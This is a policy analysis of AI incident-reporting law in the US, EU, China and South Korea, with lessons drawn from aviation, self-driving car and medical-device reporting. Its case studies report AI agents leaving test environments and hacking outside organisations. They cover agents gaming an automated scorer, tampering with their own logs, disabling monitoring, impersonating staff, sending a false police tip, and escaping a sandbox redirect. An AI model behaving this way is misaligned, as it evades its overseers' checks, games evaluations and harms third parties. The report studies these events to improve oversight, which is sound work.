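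| An agent disables its monitoring and hides this from its developer | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Not reportable unless it leads to a listed harm | Control incident, if significant |
| A closed connection stops an agent from leaving its test environment | Not reportable unless the agent's deception qualifies | Not reportable by itself | Near miss |

The federal definitions cover the most early warnings, but only the voluntary document uses them. Its final stage consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer writes that the document creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Companies are not legally required to use these channels.

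### The White House task force

On 9 October, a week before that document appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional". It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had used government systems without authorisation.

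Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement also did not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately". It did mention a memorandum of understanding between the task force and the leading American developers. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions rather than create duties that a court would enforce, though a company might still comply to protect its relationship with the government.

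At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a proper procedure for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force also adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day window for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The window closes on 12 February 2027, counting from the meeting.

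In November the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). That could add reports from victims to those from developers. But at the end of the month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves what to report, when and how.

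### China and South Korea

China has much shorter deadlines, but they come from its cybersecurity rules rather than from a law on AI incidents. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively major or worse incident under the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority. They could have to report an AI agent that brought down a large network, but probably not one that only deceived its developer.

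China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services separately require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty covers much that no American or European incident law does, including some political speech, but it is not designed to detect loss of control.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computation to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry. The Act itself sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents, so the ministry may learn how a company handles incidents without hearing promptly about any particular one.

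## What happened when the rules met real incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly two days after its first internal alert, although probably no law required it to. Noticing the attack had taken much longer. Most of the dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

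| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
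| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI says the people who handled the 5 July outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. This complicates any deadline that runs from discovery, because one team can know something that the people responsible for reporting do not. If a 15-day deadline had started when the first team saw unauthorised internet use, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in.

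The message of 17 July shows that OpenAI did not yet suspect itself. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to look for serious incidents in outside sources, including media reports and research papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Hugging Face's announcement was such a source, but OpenAI at first treated it as news about a supplier.

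OpenAI also had records of what its agents were doing and thinking. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that such records offer little practical protection, because being able to spot trouble in one agent's reasoning is different from raising an alarm across millions of agents. OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI also appears to have told the EU's AI Office early. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the public learned of them. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of making the connection, well inside the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

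### What could the outside investigators examine?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's post notes otherwise.

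The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI defined that period as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives a longer window starting on 26 June. Both windows exclude the late-May observations and the six days between the height of the attack and OpenAI's alert. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it investigated and fixed them.

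Within those limits, the investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers, a problem that better protection of test answers would not fix. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

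The investigation was much less useful for judging the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the investigators' work but told Mission Local that it left open what OpenAI knew and when. Investigations that depend on the company's invitation will probably often have this gap, since the company has the most to lose from that question. A regulator that can demand documents could pursue the question without an invitation.

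### Why didn't California require a report?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

On a straightforward reading, the incident did not meet three of SB 53's four triggers. The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and neither is known to have occurred. The third requires a catastrophe as the law defines it, and the harm fell far short of that.

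It is less clear whether the fourth trigger, deception of the developer, applies. Agents that falsify logs to fool a scorer could well count as deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill.

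The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which suggests that the deception met this test, though a company could use that phrase without conceding a legal point. METR and Redwood published their findings on log tampering 16 days after Snow spoke. California's answer may still be right, but it is less obviously right for this trigger than for the other three.

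If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, counting from the day it linked its agents to the attack. It disclosed the incident publicly two weeks before that deadline. A broader trigger would therefore have made little difference to when California learned of this incident, though it would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent.

The newer state laws would probably not change the outcome. Fischer and Presta write that Illinois' SB 315, like New York's RAISE Act, has a 72-hour deadline but essentially the same definition as California's law. They think no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

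### Was the attack reportable in the EU?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act. DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack, because the attack caused none of the harms it lists. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

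The Code of Practice, however, suggests that serious cybersecurity breaches do count, since it sets a deadline specifically for them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that such breaches never count. A company that had not signed could make that argument more easily.

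The other dispute is whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Küsters believes the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never released the model mainly responsible. Andrš (2026) replies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company has never released to the public.

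Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Both conclusions are plausible given the facts. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has released, so the company could not attribute everything to an internal prototype. The agents also compromised another company's systems, which makes the harm easier to establish. If an unreleased model, working alone, disabled the monitoring on its developer's own network and hurt nobody, the argument for a duty to report would be much weaker, because there would be no released model and no outside victim. Regulators might still badly want to know about such an incident.

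OpenAI's practice shows how unclear the reporting standard is. It filed a report with the EU after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was filed under. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another event, the "RubyGems" incident. The AI Office already knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

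| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Did the Hugging Face attack trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state, though the deception trigger is arguable |
| New York and Illinois | No, both start in 2027 | Probably not, as they use much the same definition |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, though the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Disputed |
| US federal practices | No, the agencies published them in October | It fits their definition of a control incident, but reporting is voluntary |

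### Anthropic's disclosures, and three dates that matter

Anthropic's model Claude also carried out break-ins in the summer, when it reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, including practice visa forms that went to a live government site and the false tip to the Philadelphia police that Hoefer describes.

Whether the visa forms count as a control incident under the federal definition may depend on whether the model's action was "uninstructed". If the model was told to submit a practice form and the address happened to be real, it followed its instructions and the fault lay with whoever set up the exercise. If it was told to stay inside a simulation and sought out the real site, that could be a control incident. The government office would receive the same useless forms in both cases, so it could not tell which had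 happened without the developer's records.

The false tip shows how long a harmful act can go unnoticed even by the company responsible. The model sent it in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and disclosed it in October.

The first gap was about two months or more, and the second was at most a few weeks. Reporting laws limit only the second gap. SB 53 would have covered the tip only if somebody had been hurt, and even then a report in early October would have been on time. For a police force, though, the first gap probably matters more, because officers may act on a tip the day it arrives.

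In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to detect the attack and about another day to disclose it. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered its breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A legal reporting deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, but it would not have shortened the two months in which Anthropic did not know about the tip.

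Victims can also detect incidents. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But smaller organisations may have no security team capable of this, and a police force that receives a believable false tip has no particular reason to suspect an AI. The developer's own monitoring may be the only way to discover incidents like those.

### What followed

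Lawmakers and OpenAI drew different lessons from the attack. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. These requirements would address the delay in detection, which a shorter reporting deadline would not.

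The proposal would also suit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the extra rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because large companies can absorb the cost more easily than smaller ones can. OpenAI says its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and caused costly delays to research. OpenAI could have both motives, and the proposal could be good policy regardless. The state could address the concern about competition by applying the heaviest duties only to developers above SB 53's existing revenue threshold.

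State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the veto of SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which would have required annual outside audits. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The office of Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, replied that he had since signed SB 53, which legislators designed to be updated as threats evolve. Audits might have exposed OpenAI's weak monitoring earlier.

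California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Before the lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had deliberately left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. It also admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The missing safeguards explain why the models did not refuse to hack, but not why OpenAI failed to notice for a week that they were hacking someone else.

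The lawsuit shows that an incident can fall below a reporting threshold and still have legal consequences. Ordinary hacking law is harder to apply because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and it is hard to identify who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under that act.

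Federal inquiries rest on consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of that law, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

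In Europe, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act reached this far.

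Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, the Commission says it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption for research. This would let the Commission pursue the companies without first deciding whether they had to report the attacks. If it won a case on that basis, developers would have to take more care with internal tests but might still not know when to report incidents.

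### How far do these cases generalise?

These cases show that an AI model can harm outsiders before its release, and that a company that discovers a break-in by its own AI agents may have no clear duty to report it to California.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED warned that silence from the others did not mean they had none. It later emerged that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google disclosed this nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according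 to Fischer and Presta. So OpenAI and Anthropic may have had more incidents than their competitors, monitored their systems better, or been more willing to disclose what they found.

It is also too early to tell whether the lawsuits and inquiries will discourage disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account in August and faced a lawsuit in November, so other companies may decide to say less. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous. Anthropic made its October disclosures after Bonta had announced an investigation of OpenAI, which is weak evidence against a strong chilling effect. An incident that only the developer could know about would be a better test, but outsiders would not notice if the developer kept quiet.

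Official figures may not soon show whether companies are complying with SB 53. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the incident reports sent to California's legislators and governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the state's first annual summary, due in 2027, lists no critical safety incidents, that could mean that no incidents qualified, that companies failed to detect those that did, or that companies detected them but did not report them.

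## What have aviation, self-driving cars and medical devices taught about reporting?

American regulators have collected reports of failures in planes, cars and medical devices for much longer than any AI office has existed. Some of these reporting systems still miss many failures, and even good reports have gone unused before a disaster.

### How does aviation get people to report their own mistakes?

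On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

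The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could also punish them, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

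Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to an altitude meant for another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and she sends NASA a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her to clear up a detail. They remove everything that could identify her, send back the strip of the form that carries her name, and eventually destroy the original. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. The analysts are not allowed to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

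The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn of her mistake from radar and find that she broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
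- She can prove that she filed the report within 10 days.

The returned strip is her proof that she filed the report, and NASA keeps no copy, so she alone decides whether to reveal it. This safe harbour does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* says that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties, so the reports may over-represent incidents in which the pilot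 might have broken a rule. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify the reports.

The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is mostly anecdotal. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that crews could have trouble seeing in bad weather. NASA says the system also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against distractions at critical stages of a flight. Both examples come from NASA, which runs the system and calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The small fixes are easier to believe than the large claims because each one can be traced to a specific report.

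### What do independent investigators add?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and determines their probable cause. Unlike ASRS, it checks people's accounts against recordings, radar and wreckage, then publishes its analysis. Its independence from the FAA matters because the FAA runs air traffic control and may have contributed to an accident under investigation.

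On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026) gave Congress the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". A voluntary report could not have revealed this, because everyone who might have noticed it died.

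The investigation also found that pilots had used one reporting system to file 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 1.5 a month. Radar data showed that on two helicopter routes alone, helicopters came within 500 feet of airplanes an average of 5.6 times a month. The FAA had this data but had not used it to track close encounters. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 events around the airport over three years. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision.

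Reports do little good unless they reach someone who can act on them. Airport controllers had noticed the danger and proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but met resistance within the FAA. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft kept setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The NTSB cannot force changes either. On 11 March 2025 it urged the FAA to restrict helicopters on the route where the collision happened, and three days later the FAA removed that section from its charts. In January 2026 the board issued 50 recommendations. In July, Homendy (2026) said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. Public pressure seems to have worked better in the weeks after the crash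 than eighteen months later.

Many countries do not release final reports on all their airline accidents. A Flight Safety Foundation report, cited by Airways, found that investigators had released final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024.

### What must self-driving car companies report?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has made reporting compulsory since 2021 through a standing order that now names 106 companies. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while the driver stays alert.

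A crash on a public road counts under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) if the driving software was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore cannot exclude a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver a moment before impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
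| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Only property damage | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some minor crashes | No report |

The time limit starts when the company receives any notice of the crash, even if that notice is a news story or an unproven allegation in a lawsuit. The company must report before it investigates, so it has less room to delay than if it could establish the cause first. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

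In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimated that the agency would receive about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. At two hours per report, that comes to around 175 hours a year per company, including updates. This seems a modest burden, although a carmaker can tell that an air bag went off much more easily than an AI developer can tell that a chatbot harmed someone.

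NHTSA says the reports have informed numerous investigations of Level 2 systems. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can act to get the vehicles repaired or taken off the road. The order is therefore useful as an early warning, but much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies do not have to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles drive. When commenters asked for mileage, the agency declined, saying it had not designed the order to produce scorecards and could request mileage during an investigation.

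Adjusting for mileage would not by itself make carmakers' crash counts comparable. Suppose two carmakers' vehicles drive the same distance and each have 100 reportable crashes. One company learns of 90 because its cars transmit data automatically, while the other relies on calls from owners and learns of 20. The first would appear four and a half times as dangerous because its monitoring is better. In a letter about Tesla, the Office of Senator Markey raised the related problem that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data. Companies may therefore be slowest to learn of some of the worst crashes, unless the police, a journalist or a relative tells them.

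### What happened when companies reported late or left things out?

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the one-day limit that then applied, but its written report left out the dragging. NHTSA could learn of it from a video Cruise had shown the agency, which included what happened after the impact, but anyone relying on the written report alone would have misunderstood the crash.

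NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports on the crash had left out these details. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for better reporting (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*). The other consequences were probably more serious for the company. California revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, and it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. A reporting rule has more force when the company also needs a regulator's permission to operate.

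In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding crash reports that the company had submitted "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes these late reports as numerous. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA could not tell such a fault from a deliberate delay by reading the reports alone, so it also needs the power to audit companies.

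### Why are there so few useful reports on medical AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The rule therefore covers some near misses, unlike NHTSA's order. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA has published these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

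Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the FDA's MAUDE database for reports on more than 800 AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023 (*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, 2025). They found fewer than 1,000 reports, nearly all about a handful of products. The shortage of reports on the other devices is poor evidence that they are safe, though most of them may be very safe. If software overlooks a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the patient may not discover the cancer for a year, and by then perhaps nobody will think to blame the software.

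Many reports also lack the information needed to identify an AI failure. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 25.2% potentially involved the AI, but another 34.5% contained too little information to tell. A device that uses AI can still fail because of a broken cable, so a count of all reports on such devices would mix AI failures with unrelated faults.

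Even so, the database can reveal patterns. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 events. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device itself. That supports testing the staff as well as the software, as in the triage example. The percentages cover only events that people chose or were obliged to report, so they may not hold for all failures.

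### Which conditions made reports useful?

None of these systems has everything a regulator would want.

| System | Does it collect a measure of use? | Can the recipient punish the reporter? | Who investigates? | Who can require a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No | No | Nobody verifies the reports, but the NTSB investigates accidents | The FAA |
| NHTSA's standing order | No | Yes | NHTSA | NHTSA |
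| FDA device reports | No | Yes | The manufacturer, and the FDA if it follows up | The FDA |

A trusted recipient matters most when the reporter could easily keep quiet. A pilot who corrects a wrong altitude within seconds may be the only person who knows about it, so a threat of punishment would probably discourage the pilot from reporting it. A serious car crash leaves wreckage and police and hospital records, so NHTSA can demand a report and have some chance of catching a company that fails to send one. When an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own network, the developer can conceal it as easily as the pilot can conceal the error, but the attack on Hugging Face was harder to conceal.

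Regulators also need to count events consistently and measure how much a technology is used. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of them. This would make it possible to compare airports and notice when one was getting worse. The FAA would still need the number of flights to turn those counts into rates.

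Investigators and the power to require fixes made the clearest difference in these cases. The NTSB worked out why the helicopter crew had missed the instruction, and Cruise had to answer to regulators that could restrict its cars. Before the Washington crash, the FAA had the power to move the helicopter route, the data to justify moving it, and a proposal from its own controllers. It did not act, so more reports would not necessarily have helped.

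### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Chatbots have no agreed unit of use like the mile. The conversation would not work as one, because some conversations are about recipes and others about drug overdoses. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations in a year, 1 million of them about medicine, and gives 100 harmful medical answers. The next year, more programming use raises the total to 30 million. Medical conversations stay at 1 million, but the model gives 200 harmful answers in them. Harmful answers per million conversations fall from 10 to 6.7, even though the risk to medical users has doubled. A regulator would need separate measures for the main uses, and the developer may not know which conversations belong to which use.

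Reports on AI incidents can also go out of date quickly. An aircraft model can stay in service for decades, so a report from last year may still describe today's aircraft. If an AI developer replaces its model every three months, a report that arrives as late as some of Tesla's may concern a version nobody uses any more. It could still be worth reading, because a new version often has the same flaws as the last one. Investigators would need to know exactly which version was running and with what instructions and safeguards.

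Medical device reports are probably the closest match for AI that fails without visible damage. Someone has to look for failures such as a missed tumour or a hiring tool's unfair rejections, much as radar data revealed close encounters that pilots had not reported. AI developers often have detailed logs to search, but the FAA had its radar data too, so having records doesn't guarantee that anyone will search them.

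The appeal of ASRS to pilots would also be hard to copy. A pilot may report a mistake to protect her licence, but an AI engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend. The engineer is more likely to fear losing a job, which is a reason for the whistleblower protections that Bommasani and colleagues favour. Removing names would also protect people less in AI. A pilot is one of many thousands, but readers could often guess which frontier developer an account described, and perhaps which team. Some accounts would be dangerous to publish even without names. Pilots can learn from a colleague's misreading of a chart, but an account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon could help the next person do it.

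AI investigators have one advantage over the NTSB, which cannot repeat a fatal flight. If a developer has kept the model and the full record of what happened, investigators can rerun the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail to see how often the failure returns. The developer can then sometimes correct every copy of an online model at once, while an airline might need months to modify its fleet, though the update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

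## How should an AI incident reporting system be designed?

The design of a reporting system depends on what the reports are for. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs solid proof about a few serious cases, while one that wants to prevent the next failure needs many candid reports, including routine ones. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim list the policy goal first among seven design choices. Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations, most of them aimed at prevention.

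### Should near misses count?

Near misses happen more often than injuries and often have the same cause. For example, pharmacists catch nineteen wrong labels for each one they miss. GovAI therefore recommends requiring companies to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted way to do this.

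The main objection to a low threshold is that the agency would receive more reports than it could handle. The figures below are invented and based on 30 minutes to read each report and 1,600 working hours a year per analyst.

| What companies must report | Reports a year | Share that matter | Useful reports | Reading time | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 hours | Less than 1 |
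| Serious harm and serious near misses | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 2,500 hours | 1.6 |
| Every uninstructed action by an AI | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100,000 hours | 62.5 |

Adding serious near misses to the reporting rule requires six hours of reading for each extra useful report. Adding every uninstructed action as well requires 195 hours for each further useful report. An office with two analysts could read every report if the rule stopped at serious near misses. Under the broadest rule, it could read only 3.2% of the reports. If it chose those at random, it would find about 32 useful ones, fewer than under the narrowest rule, which includes neither addition. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, counts triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

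Software could filter the reports first. If it discarded 95% of them but kept 90% of the useful ones, reading the rest would take just over three analysts. But it would probably be worst at recognising new kinds of failure, which a regulator especially needs to see.

Another option is to make near-miss reports voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal like this, which would require reports only for high-consequence events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. But careful companies would probably send most of the voluntary reports, so the agency would learn least about the careless ones. Requiring reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm would avoid this. Companies could report other near misses as quarterly totals by type.

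### What about training, testing and internal use?

GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats it as evidence that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

The argument against treating bad behaviour found in testing as a reportable incident is that testers try to provoke it. If every successful attempt had to be reported, the companies that tested hardest would have the most to report, and some might test less.

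A rule could distinguish misbehaviour that stays inside a test from misbehaviour that affects systems outside it. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

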